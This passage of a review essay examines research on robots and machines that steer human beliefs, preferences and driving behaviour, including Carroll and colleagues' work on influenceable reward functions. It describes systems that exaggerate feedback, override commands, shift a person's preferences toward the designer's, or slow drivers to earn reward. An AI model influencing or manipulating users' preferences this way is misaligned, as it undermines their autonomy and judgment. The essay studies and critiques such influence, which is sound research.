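| 50% | 0.732 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 0% | 0.488 | 1.76 | 0 |

At 0%, the person learns as much as they would have without help, so the robot has made three tries harder with no benefit. The outcome could be even worse, because people rarely know how much lag the robot added. Someone who starts to blame the robot for all of the lag may stop correcting for the part it didn't add.

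Shared control can help people find out whether a weak motor explains the arm's behavior. If the robot sends a command while the person is holding still, the arm moves, which a weak motor can't explain. A person might also treat the arm with exaggerated lag as separate from the normal arm. In Heald and colleagues' context model, an abrupt change can lead a learner to create a new memory. The person might then store what they learn from the exaggerated lag in that memory, with little effect on what they expect from the normal arm.

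Tian and colleagues assume that people plan as though the robot adds nothing. That may be reasonable for a few minutes with an unfamiliar machine, but it is harder to defend when someone uses the robot for weeks. The survey results they report cover performance and understanding, so they don't show whether anyone noticed the robot's guidance. Even if people never suspect the guidance, an exaggeration that suits the average person may be the wrong size for someone who learns at a different rate.

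### Showing people what a robot can't do

A robot can also teach with evidence that isn't misleading. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) studied a robot arm with real limitations its human partner didn't know about. The robot and the person repeatedly cleared a table by putting objects into bins. The robot didn't know where one bin was and could knock another off the table when it reached for the closest bottle. It also couldn't lift the farthest bottle while it held water.

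The robot acts first in each round, and the person chooses the best reply according to the payoffs they believe in. These are the true payoffs, counted as objects in the bins at the end of the round:

| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
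| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, the person has no reason to do anything except clear the cups. When the robot tries an action and things go wrong, the person learns the true payoffs for that action with a fixed probability, which Nikolaidis and colleagues set at 90%. Unlike the person who corrects a fifth of a gap, they learn either all of an action's payoffs in a round or none of them. They never forget what they have learned, and seeing one action teaches them nothing about the others.

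Whether the robot should reveal a limitation depends on how many rounds are left. The expected totals below follow from the payoffs and the 90% chance of learning.

| Rounds | Always idle | Always the closest bottle | Always both bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.78 | 7.56 |

With one or two rounds, the robot should stay idle and let the person do what they already know. With three, it should try to pick up both bottles, even though it expects to fail in the first round, because the person will probably learn from that failure to move the bin and empty the bottle. If the chance of learning were below about 63%, staying idle would be better even with three rounds.

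The robot must also keep track of what the person knows. If it can't tell directly whether the person has learned, each action is in one of three conditions: the robot hasn't tried it, the robot has tried it but doesn't know whether the person learned, or the person has shown that they learned. Twenty actions therefore give about 3.5 billion combinations. If the robot can see after every round whether the person has learned, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of actions times the number of rounds.

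This shortcut relies on a proof by Nikolaidis and colleagues that once the person has learned an action's payoffs and the robot's best plan uses that action, the robot should keep using it until the end. If revealing a better action in a later round were worthwhile, revealing it earlier would have been better, because more rounds would have benefited. So in this model, the robot never teaches an easy action to prepare the person for a harder one. It might if learning about one action helped people understand another, but that can't happen in this model.

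Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model with 60 people, who each played three rounds. They compared a robot using the model with one that assumed people learn the payoffs of every action after seeing any one of them. The second robot started with the closest bottle, because it expected people to learn just as much from that action at a smaller loss, and then tried to pick up both. The robot using the new model tried to pick up both from the start.

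Teams with the new model earned 42% more when the robot had to infer from people's actions what they had learned. In the other condition, an experimenter asked people after each round what they would do if the robot repeated its action, then entered their answers into the program. Here, the new model raised earnings by 52%. The model's overall effect was significant (F(1,56) = 18.58, p < 0.001), but asking people made no significant difference.

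The participants' choices show where the other robot's assumption failed. In the condition where that robot had to infer what people knew, six of the ten participants still hadn't emptied the bottle in the second round. They had seen the robot knock over a bin, but they couldn't learn how strong it was from that. The new model's predictions were closer but not exact. Teams earned more in the first round than it predicted because three of eleven people emptied the bottle simply because they had time, not knowing that the robot couldn't lift it full. Teams earned less than predicted in the second round because only 73% of people had learned to empty the bottle, compared with the 90% assumed in the model. By the third round, everyone had learned.

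Nikolaidis and colleagues also simulated the two approaches on 1,000 randomly generated payoff tables for each length of game. The new model did better over a wide range of lengths. Its advantage shrank in very long games because people eventually learned the true payoffs with either approach.

The participants had more help than the model assumes. When the robot couldn't lift the bottle, the experimenter told them it had failed, and they saw a message that its motors had exceeded their torque limits and a short explanation of torque. The 73% therefore reflects what people learned from a failure plus a hint. The study didn't compare the robot with one that simply told people to empty the bottle, which might have taught them the same thing without the loss of a round.

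## Redirecting what a person learns or wants

When a robot teaches someone how far its arm lags, we can measure the lag to check whether the person learned it correctly. The same planning method can also lead a person to choose another tray, reach for a cup along another path or turn a table the other way. Sometimes the person's first choice was factually mistaken, but often the robot's designer just prefers a different outcome, and no measurement can determine who is right.

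The difference still matters after the robot stops influencing the person. If exaggeration leaves someone expecting too large a lag, they correct that expectation when they see the arm's actual lag. Someone who has come to prefer a different path gets no such correction, because a preference is not a prediction that the next try could contradict.

### Changing a simulated person's goal

Tian and colleagues simulated two cases in which the person understands the arm perfectly but wants something that the robot treats as a mistake. In the first, the task with three trays, the person hasn't noticed that only one tray has room. In the second, the person wants to move the robot's hand straight to a cup. Grasps tend to fail after this motion and work more often if the hand first moves above the cup and then straight down.

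The robot's reward penalizes poor task performance, measured against the tray or path that the robot treats as correct, and departures from the person's command. Unlike the teaching robot's reward, it has no term for the person's internal model. Changing the person's mind can still increase the reward, because someone who already heads for the robot's tray gives commands that the robot doesn't need to correct.

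An invented example shows when overriding the person is worthwhile. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for each trip to a full tray and 3 points each time it overrides the person, and the person changes trays after two overridden trips. Overriding then loses a total of 6 points, while following the person loses 2 points on every trip, so overriding is better if there are more than three trips. A robot that assumes the person will never change compares losing 3 points with losing 2 on each trip, so it follows the person every time.

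The simulations showed a similar pattern. The robot that planned with the fitted learning rule worked harder early on, then helped less and achieved a lower task cost. A robot that assumed fixed preferences pushed too weakly to change the person's goal. After repeated penalties for the disagreement, it ended up carrying out the person's commands unaltered.

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that these results assume the robot knows best. They specified the right tray and the better path for the robot, then scored the outcome by the same standard. The simulations don't test whether a robot could find out which goal is better, and no real people took part.

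The simulated people also could not notice the robot's mistakes, because they took the motion it added as evidence about which goal was right. In the earlier example, a person who gave the first tray a probability of 90% stayed with it after one motion that favored the second. After three such motions, the person would give the second tray a probability of 59% and the first 39%. This calculation does not include whether the second tray has room, so a robot with a faulty sensor could lead the person to a full tray just as quickly.

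Tian and colleagues note that one could also describe the person's reward as constant while their subgoals change. This description suits the trays, since the person presumably wants any tray with room. A robot that pointed at the full trays would correct a false belief and leave the choice to the person. The cup example is less clear. Someone may reach straight for the cup because they expect that to work, and failed grasps would be evidence against that expectation. But they may also dislike an arm that comes down from above, and a failure rate can't show that this dislike is wrong.

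### Leading the adaptable and yielding to the stubborn

People differ in how readily they follow a robot's lead. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) uses the bounded-memory adaptation model to represent how people adapt in a form that a robot can plan with. The standard example is a person and a robot carrying a table together, which they can turn clockwise or counterclockwise.

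*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) defines a *mode* as a fixed rule that gives both partners' actions in every situation, such as the rule for turning the table clockwise. In its model, the person follows one mode at each step and observes which mode the robot follows. If the two differ, the person may switch to the robot's mode at the next step. *Adaptability* is the person's inclination to switch. The person judges the robot's mode from only the last few steps, because someone carrying a table has little time to reason about the whole history.

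This short memory keeps the state small. The robot has to track only the table, the person's mode, the last few steps and a belief about the person's adaptability, which it can't observe directly.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability that a person switches after a disagreement, called their adaptability, is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.1. Turning the table the robot's way earns 5 points more than turning it the person's way, and the team loses 1 point for each step in which the two pull in opposite directions. Each time the person refuses to switch, the robot assigns a higher probability to the person being stubborn, with an adaptability of 0.1.

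| Refusals so far | Probability that the person is adaptable | Chance that they switch if the robot insists | Expected gain from insisting once more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | −0.20 |

The robot therefore insists twice. If the person refuses both times, it yields and turns the table their way.

*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) tested this policy with real people in the table-carrying study, comparing a robot that used it with one that carried out the best strategy whether or not the person was adaptable. People found the robot that took account of their adaptability more trustworthy (p = 0.048), though a result so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 is weak evidence by itself.

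The other comparison is with a robot that only adapts to the person. According to *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), teams did significantly better when the robot could also lead, and trust ratings were comparable. The experiments covered collaborative manipulation, social navigation and shared autonomy. The robot that could lead had an advantage because many people adapted to it, so the gain would shrink in a group less willing to adapt.

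Shared autonomy makes the inference harder because only the robot's actions change the physical world and neither the person nor the robot can fully observe the other's goal. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) had the robot comply with stubborn people to keep their trust. Teams performed better than with a robot that strictly followed people's preferences, and trust in the robot stayed high.

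Stubbornness may also change during a task. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, use a measure of it that varies over time. Their robot follows when the person's preferred path conflicts with its plan and the person's stubbornness exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it leads. It also plans with a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate. They collected feedback from 20 people, but demonstrated the gain in performance through simulations.

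Adaptability describes only whether a person switches to the robot's way. Someone may turn the table that way because it looks easier or because they are tired of pulling against a machine, and the robot would infer the same adaptability in both cases. The robot also most often leads the people who are least inclined to resist, which is efficient if its way is better. As with the trays, the designer decides which way is better by setting the reward.

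### Steering without a model of learning

All these robots plan with some account of how people change. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, show that a machine can sometimes steer people without one. They ran three online experiments, each with 20 different people. A person moved a cursor sideways to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The size of the bar depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number m that the machine chose and the person never saw. Each side had its own cost:

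person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

The person would do best with h at 0.1 and m at 0.7, while the machine would do best with both at 0. Neither side controls both numbers, so the outcome depends on how each takes the other into account. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, gives several possible outcomes. The costs in the table are calculated from the two formulas.

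| Outcome | What it means | h and m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own action | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | The person chooses in light of how the machine will reply, and the machine makes its best reply | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | Each side correctly expects how the other reacts to changes, and does its best given that expectation | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
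| Machine-led reverse Stackelberg equilibrium | The machine commits to a rule for replying, chosen so that the person's best action under it suits the machine | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine moved its number toward the cursor by a fixed share of the gap, 60 times a second:

next m = m + rate × (h − m)

Chasnov and colleagues tried seven rates. At a rate of 0, the machine stayed at −0.2, its value in the Nash equilibrium, and people settled near −0.2 too. At a rate of 1, the machine copied the cursor, and people settled near 0.2, the human-led Stackelberg outcome. The average cursor position didn't differ significantly from the prediction at either extreme (p = 0.20 and p = 0.49).

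Speed alone can't explain the shift. If the person also followed the slope of their own cost while treating m as fixed, they would stop moving only when h = m/3 − 2/15, and the machine would stop only when m = h. Both conditions hold only at −0.2, the Nash equilibrium, so two such learners could settle nowhere else, however fast either one adapted. People went to 0.2 instead, which shows that the machine's reactions affected their choices.

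The participants didn't have to know there was a machine. Chasnov and colleagues simulated a person who nudges the cursor, waits to see how the bar changes, and moves in the better direction. A fast machine has already reacted by the time this person looks at the bar, so its reaction becomes part of what the person learns about the cursor. The simulated person moved from one outcome to the other as the machine's rate rose, much as the real participants did.

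In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people replied. It set m to h times a number, called the slope, and ran pairs of trials that differed only in a constant added to m. The change in the cursor's position, divided by the change in m, gave the slope of the person's reply. The machine then switched to its best rule against that reply, and repeated the process ten times. The person's predicted reply slope is −0.2 at the start, for which the machine's best slope is 1.17. But people reply differently to the new slope, and in theory the person's slope settles at about −0.54 and the machine's at about 1.35.

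By the last round, neither slope differed significantly from these predictions, though the actions still fell somewhat short of the predicted point. The change favored the person. According to the table, the machine's cost roughly doubled, from 0.020 to 0.043, so the machine did worse by estimating people's replies and making its best reply to them. Each time the machine updated its own rule, it treated the person's response rule as fixed, even though the update changed how the person responded.

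The third experiment removed this estimate. The machine again tried pairs of slopes, but compared only its own cost in the two trials and moved the slope in the direction that lowered that cost. The table shows the predictions for a person who always finds the smallest bar.

| Machine's slope | Person's best h | Resulting m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
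| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| 5/11 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

At a slope of 5/11, the machine's optimum becomes the best place for the person too. When the cursor is at 0, moving it slightly to the right directly raises the person's cost by 2/15 per unit. It also raises the machine's number by 5/11 per unit, which lowers the person's cost by 22/75 × 5/11 = 2/15 per unit. The two effects cancel, so the person has no reason to move the cursor.

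After ten rounds, people's actions had moved from the human-led Stackelberg outcome to near the machine's optimum. The remaining difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07 for the person's action and 0.06 for the machine's), and the machine's slope had not quite reached 5/11. The tests also seem to use nine observations instead of 20. Dividing a *t* statistic by the reported effect size should give the square root of the number of observations, and for this experiment the result is about 3.

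Further runs make the result more credible. Chasnov and colleagues repeated the third experiment twice, once with a different starting slope and 20 people, and once with nine different machine optima and 18 people. In both, the range spanning the middle half of people's actions included the machine's optimum by the later rounds. Actions also shifted toward the machine's optimum in a version with non-quadratic costs.

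Steering people's behavior therefore doesn't always require a model of how they learn. The machine in the third experiment had to see the cursor, because it multiplied the cursor's position by a slope to get its number, but it adjusted that slope using only its own cost. It didn't estimate what people wanted or believed, or how they learned. It measured what each of its rules led to, whereas the robot that assumed fixed preferences in Tian and colleagues' simulations planned with a wrong model of people and gave up.

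The method still requires people to settle within the 20 seconds of a trial. Otherwise, the difference between two trials would mix the effect of the slope with whatever the person had learned in the meantime. The machine must also be able to measure the quantity it is meant to improve. It can do this for an objective that depends on visible actions, but not for the gap between a person's expected lag and the true one, which a robot can only estimate through a model or by testing the person afterwards.

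The method can also serve the person instead of the machine. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), the machine tries to minimize a cost that only the human knows, as when an exoskeleton adapts to reduce the energy a person spends on walking. The usual approach infers that cost from behavior, but Isa and colleagues point out that this inference can be hard to solve, lack a unique answer, or depend heavily on small details of the data. They instead use a learning algorithm based on game theory.

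### By which preferences to judge the result

The person's cost function stayed the same throughout the cursor experiments, so it is easy to tell whether the person ended up worse off. By the formulas, the third machine raised the person's cost from 0.080 to 0.096, which is still below the 0.144 of the Nash equilibrium. But a robot that changes what a person wants also changes the standard by which that person would judge the outcome.

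In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the Markov decision process so that a person's preferences can change and the system's actions can affect those preferences. They show that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways those people may not want. Tian and colleagues' fixed-preference robot avoided this because it planned with a model in which people do not change. A system that learns by trial and error from real people may still learn to influence them this way, much as the third cursor machine found the slope that suited it.

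In an invented example, a person values a straight reach for a cup at 5 and a reach from above at 3. If the robot reaches from above twice despite this preference, the person's value for that motion rises to 6 and their value for the straight reach falls to 3. Over ten reaches, the robot can either leave the person's preference as it is or change it.

| Preferences that count | Total if left alone | Total if influenced |
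|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | 50 | 30 |
| Those at the end of each course | 50 | 60 |
| Those held at each moment | 50 | 54 |

Judging by the person's starting preferences protects them from manipulation but also counts welcome changes as losses. Tian and colleagues mention people who like something only after trying it. A robot that followed this standard would never have a reason to help them try it.

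Judging the robot by the person's final preferences allows for such discoveries, but it also rewards the robot for making people easy to please. A robot that could lead someone to love whatever it does with the least effort would score very well. Judging each moment by the preferences held at that moment weakens this incentive, because the reaches that the person dislikes along the way count against the robot. If enough reaches remain, though, the robot still scores higher by influencing the person's preferences.

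One could instead use the preferences the person would have developed without the robot. In this example, they are the same as the starting preferences. In general, finding them requires predicting how the person would have changed on their own, with a learning rule fitted to people the robot didn't influence. Preferences that develop without the robot's influence may also rest on ignorance, like the choice of a full tray.

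A designer can also specify the correct preferences in advance, as Tian and colleagues did. This gives a clear answer if the designer is right, but it doesn't explain how anyone could check that. A more cautious standard would permit a change only if it is an improvement by both the person's earlier and later preferences. This standard would forbid the change in the example, as well as many changes that people are later glad of.

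Designers can avoid choosing a standard by limiting how far ahead the robot plans. A robot that considers only the next reach has no reason to sacrifice anything now to change a person's mind later, and Carroll and colleagues find that doing so can partly reduce unwanted influence. But short planning also weakens teaching, as with the lagging arm, and a robot that doesn't plan to influence anyone can still do so by accident. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success when preferences change, and found that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too risk-averse.

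Even with an agreed standard, the totals in the example may be impossible to measure. The noisily rational formula uses the values only after multiplying them by β. Suppose the person's later values were 3 and 1.5 instead of 6 and 3, and β were twice as large. Every choice would have the same probability as before, but the total with influence, judged moment by moment, would fall from 54 to 30, so leaving the person alone would be better. Asking people for ratings doesn't fully solve this, because a person's 6 after the change may not mean what a 6 would have meant to them before.

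## When people learn faster or differently than the model assumes

A robot that teaches by exaggeration has to stop exaggerating at the right moment, which depends on how fast the person learns. In the earlier plan, the lagging arm showed a lag of 2 for three tries and then its true lag of 1. That plan suited a person who corrects a fifth of the gap between the lag they expect and the lag they see on each try, but other people come away from the same three tries with a different estimate of the lag.

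### The wrong learning rate

| Learning rate | Estimate after three tries alone | Estimate after three exaggerated tries | Tries until the error stays below 0.1, alone | The same, with exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.542 | 22 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.488 | 0.976 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 4 | 6 |

The slow learner still benefits, but less than the robot planned for. The fast learner ends up with an error of 0.75, compared with 0.125 if the robot had done nothing. After the three tries, people are closer to the truth than they would have been alone if their learning rate is below about 0.31, and further from it if their rate is higher.

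Feedback could prevent most of this harm. The fast learner's estimate of the lag reaches exactly 1, the correct value, after the first exaggerated try, so a robot that could read the estimate would stop exaggerating then. For the slow learner, it would read 0.2 and keep exaggerating.

But the robot sees only the person's gestures. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to a learning rate of 0.2 and 10% to a rate of 0.5. The person can again point either straight at the cup or 1 unit past it. After one exaggerated try, the fast learner points past the cup 95% of the time, and the expected learner, whose estimate is 0.4, does so 35% of the time. A gesture past the cup raises the probability that the person is a fast learner from 10% to only 23%, so the robot exaggerates again.

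The next gesture is even less informative. A fast learner now estimates the lag at 1.5 and points past the cup 95% of the time, while the expected learner estimates it at 0.72 and points past the cup 79% of the time. If the person points past the cup, the probability that they are a fast learner rises to only 27%. If they are one, the robot goes on to its third exaggerated try with someone who already overestimates the lag by 50%.

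Part of the problem is that this person has only two gestures, so estimates of 1.75 and 1 produce the same one. Someone who could aim anywhere would reveal the overshoot, but noise in their aim could hide it for several tries, and a biased action model could hide it for longer. Mun and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in traffic, which they call a partial-evidence problem, where a driver's momentary strategy can mask their slower-changing belief about the robot car.

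### The wrong kind of learner

In this example, the robot at least had the right form of learning rule. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) simulates what happens when the form is wrong too. In each round of a 50-round game, a simulated person proposes one of four options, each of which gives 1 point with its own unknown probability. The robot sees the proposal and chooses either that option or a different one. Only the person then sees whether the chosen option gave a point. Someone who knew the best option from the start would earn an average of 40 points per game.

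The simulated people used several learning rules:

- A *greedy* learner picks the option with the best average so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.
- A *win-stay, lose-shift* learner repeats an option that has just paid and switches at random after one that hasn't.
- A *Thompson sampling* learner picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given what they have seen.
- An *upper-credible-limit* learner favors options that could plausibly turn out to be good, with some noise.

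Chan and colleagues trained one robot for each rule and another for a person who already knows the best option but sometimes makes mistakes. They then paired every robot with every kind of person. The table shows how many points the robot's help added or removed.

| Actual learner | Robot assumes greedy | Assumes win-stay, lose-shift | Assumes Thompson sampling | Assumes upper credible limit | Assumes the person already knows |
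|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 1.28 |

Only the robot trained for greedy learners helped them, and it also helped the other three kinds of learner. A wrong model can therefore be harmless or even slightly better than the right one, but it can also make the robot's help worse than no help. Every robot here was a neural network with a memory of the game so far, so it could respond to what the person did, but this didn't always protect the person because the robot had learned to interpret their choices using only one rule.

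The robot that assumed people already knew the best option did badly with three of the four learners. Chan and colleagues show how this can happen in a simpler case with two options, one of which has a known value. The person always proposes the option that looks best so far, and the robot always chooses the option the person has proposed most often. Once both pick the known option in the same round, they pick it forever, because the person gets no new information about the other option and the robot takes each repeated proposal as more evidence of what the person wants.

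People who learn well on their own aren't necessarily the easiest to help. Someone who uses win-stay, lose-shift keeps returning to poor options, but the robot can infer from their next proposal exactly whether the last choice was rewarded. In experiments with simulated people, these learners lost only 3.5 points relative to always choosing the best option when paired with a robot suited to their strategy, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unassisted learner. Chan and colleagues note that real learning strategies may be more complicated.

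### Drivers who stop yielding

People may also change how they respond to a robot once they know it. Sagheb and colleagues examined this in the driving study mentioned earlier, with 45 people online and 10 in a simulator. Each person encountered the same robot car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

The robot car earned more reward the more it slowed the person down, and lost reward for collisions. It planned each encounter as a separate *Stackelberg game*, moving first and assuming the person would respond in the way that scored them the most points. People scored points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, so they had a reason to pass the car if they could do so safely.

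The online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. They passed significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001). The change was significant on the highway (Z = −4.583) and at the intersection (Z = −3.838), but not at the roundabout (Z = −1.155, p = 0.248). Sagheb and colleagues report that people rarely yielded at the roundabout, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The car may therefore have had little influence on them there even in the first encounter.

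People in the simulator used a steering wheel and pedals, and the measure was how far they drove in a fixed time. They drove significantly farther in the last encounter than in the first (t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001). This time the change was significant in all three settings, and the test statistic was largest in magnitude at the roundabout (t(9) = −5.6, p < 0.001). The overall test treats the same driver's results in three settings as independent, which overstates the evidence, but the tests for each setting don't have this problem.

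The study provides good evidence that the car's influence faded, but less evidence about how. It compared the first encounter with the last, so the tests don't show whether people changed gradually or suddenly switched tactics. In either case, the car's planning would fail if it relied on people responding the same way every time.

### A strategy and the rule for choosing it

The 2025 framework by Sagheb and colleagues represents such changes with two hidden variables, the person's strategy, which changes quickly, and their response rule, which changes slowly. Each changes according to its own function:

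action = function of (physical state, strategy)

next strategy = function of (physical state, both actions, strategy, response rule)

next response rule = function of (physical state, both actions, response rule)

The robot keeps a belief about both the strategy and the response rule, and updates it from what the person does.

Suppose a driver follows one of two response rules. Under the old rule, they yield 90% of the time when the robot car cuts in. Under the new one, they speed past 80% of the time. If the car initially assigns 80% probability to the old rule and the driver speeds past twice, the probability of the new rule rises from 20% to 67% after the first pass and 94% after the second. A car whose model includes only the old rule has to treat both passes as chance, and will cut in again, predicting that the driver will yield.

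Tracking the response rule also gives the car a reason to hold back. If cutting in too often would make the driver more assertive, the car may do better over many encounters by sometimes giving way.

Sagheb and colleagues derive two earlier approaches by simplifying this framework. To get the game-theoretic approach, they drop the response rule, let the person see what the robot is about to do, and set the person's strategy equal to that plan. The robot knows its own plan, so nothing remains hidden from it. It then only has to choose the plan that gives it the best result when the person makes their best reply. The car in the repeated driving study chose its actions this way.

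The learned-strategy approach, which includes the strategy codes described earlier, results from holding the response rule constant and taking the shortcut of planning as though everything hidden will be revealed at the next step. The robot then makes a single best guess about the strategy and acts on it. It can adapt to a driver who alternates between two strategies in a regular way, but if the driver starts choosing them differently, the robot has to learn the pattern again.

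These derivations explain why both approaches might fail over many encounters. They don't show that the full framework will succeed, because a robot that models a slow variable must still consider the right possibilities for it.

### How much the simulations gave away

In their first simulation, Sagheb and colleagues had a robot car try to slow down simulated drivers over 100 highway encounters. At first, the drivers reacted to the car's plan. If the car had merged in front of a driver in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver began to move first and expected the car to react. After a crash, the driver went back to reacting to the car.

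The drivers made less progress (t(99) = −10.73) and crashed less often (t(99) = −16.01) with the car that used the full framework than with the game-theoretic car. The full-framework car also earned more reward (t(99) = 14.42). All three differences were significant (p < 0.001).

A second set of simulations compared the framework with a learned-strategy method on three tasks: chasing someone around a circle, passing a car, and reaching for the same object as a person. Each task had 50 simulated people, with 100 encounters per person. The robot using the full framework succeeded more often in influencing people in all three tasks (t(49) = −6.543, −10.933 and −4.411, with p < 0.001 for each).

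Some of this advantage may have come from being given the right kinds of rules. In the highway simulation, the car's slow variable had two possible values, that the driver moves first or that the driver moves second, and the simulated drivers behaved only in those two ways. The car wasn't told which one applied or when a driver would switch. The game-theoretic car allowed for only one of the two, so it was bound to be wrong after a switch.

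Suppose the driver in the earlier two-rule example follows neither rule and instead strictly alternates, yielding at one encounter and passing at the next. Each pass favors the new rule by 8 to 1, and each yield favors the old one by 4.5 to 1. After 20 encounters, the car assigns about 99% probability to the new rule and predicts that the driver will pass at every encounter. The driver is perfectly predictable, yet the car is wrong every other time, and more data increases its confidence without improving its accuracy.

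The three other tasks don't settle the question. Sagheb and colleagues say the robot has to learn people's response rules, but not how wide a range of rules it could represent. One could measure how much knowing the right family contributes by giving the robot a slow variable with the wrong options and seeing how much of the advantage remains.

Their earlier paper does include a mixed group of simulated drivers. One car was designed on the assumption that drivers infer its objective by Bayes' rule. Sagheb and colleagues tested it with five kinds of driver, including two trained to imitate real participants' early and late encounters. Only one of the five used that form of Bayesian inference, but the car slowed all of them more than the game-theoretic car did. A method can therefore work with people it doesn't model correctly. But this car worked by making itself hard to predict, which might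 hinder many kinds of driver. And the drivers trained by imitation copied people's behavior at one stage of the study without learning further.

### Tests with a drone and a car

In tests with real people, a robot is less likely to succeed just by having the right list of rules, because nobody programmed the participants to follow them. In the first of two studies by Sagheb and colleagues, 11 people walked back and forth across a room, collecting blocks to build a tower, while a drone flew across their path. The drone tried to go first and backed up if the person insisted. Each person crossed paths 25 times with a game-theoretic drone and 25 times with one that used a simplified version of the framework.

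In the simplified version, the strategy was the person's goal, and the slow variable was the person's belief about the drone's goal. The drone planned as though it would learn the person's goal and belief two steps later. In practice, the drone varied how close people had to come before it gave way.

This drone spent significantly less time backing up than the game-theoretic one (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001). That result should be read with caution, because a paired test with 327 degrees of freedom requires 328 pairs, but 11 people with 25 encounters per drone give only 275, and crossings by the same person aren't independent. The game-theoretic drone backed up for longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The evidence for the new drone's overall advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence that the game-theoretic drone's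 influence faded.

In the second study, 20 people drove in a simulator on a highway and through an intersection. They met each of three robot cars 30 times in each setting, for 180 encounters per person. One car used the game-theoretic method, one added random noise to that method's actions, and one used the full framework.

| Effect of the type of car | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Person's progress | F(1,599) = 97.7, p < 0.001 | F(1,599) = 25.9, p < 0.001 |
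| Robot's reward | F(1,599) = 21.0, p < 0.001 | F(1,599) = 19.8, p < 0.001 |
| Collisions | F(1,599) = 8.6, p = 0.003 | F(1,599) = 75.2, p < 0.001 |

In both settings, people made less progress with the full framework's car than with either of the other two (p < 0.001). They also had fewer collisions with it at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many collisions as the noisy car (p = 0.87). Participants found the full framework's car harder to predict than the other two and felt they changed their driving more in response to it.

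Here too, the tests seem to treat encounters as independent, since 20 people with 30 encounters each make 600, one more than the 599 in the F statistics. Large differences that appear in both settings are still worth taking seriously. The comparison with the noisy car also makes it unlikely that arbitrary randomness would have worked as well.

But the study doesn't show which part of the framework produced the benefit. No car tracked strategies while holding the response rule fixed, so the benefit could have come from tracking the slow variable, planning under uncertainty, or both. "Better" also has a narrow meaning here, since the robot earned its reward by slowing down people who scored points for making progress.

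### Replanning from feedback

One way to correct for a wrong model is to replan after every observation. This has limits with the lagging arm, because the gestures that would reveal a fast learner arrive too slowly. For a few tries, the robot could hide where the arm stops, so that the person's estimate stays the same while more gestures come in. After one exaggerated try, five gestures in a row past the cup would raise the probability of a fast learner from 10% to 94%. But the person would learn nothing during those five tries, and a fast learner needs only four to learn the lag on their own.

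Mun and colleagues built their controller to replan in real time, partly because solvers for the full framework become too slow as the number of states and actions grows. The controller keeps a set of weighted guesses about the driver's slow belief and, for each one, a set of guesses about the driver's momentary strategy. It increases the weight of guesses that explain the driver's recent actions. At each step, a guess about the slow belief has a small chance of resetting to a random value, so the controller can return to a possibility it had almost ruled out.

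To reduce the partial-evidence problem, the controller also uses the running estimate described earlier, which tracks how far the driver expects the car to yield. This estimate depends on an assumed learning rule with a fixed rate, so it will lag if a driver changes their mind faster than that. The controller also plans using the average of its guesses, so it doesn't fully account for its uncertainty.

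Mun and colleagues tested the controller with people and on real vehicles, including a series of ten merges in front of the same driver, so replanning is one of the better-tested remedies. However, the controller's success doesn't show that its assumed learning rate was right.

### Planning for several kinds of learner

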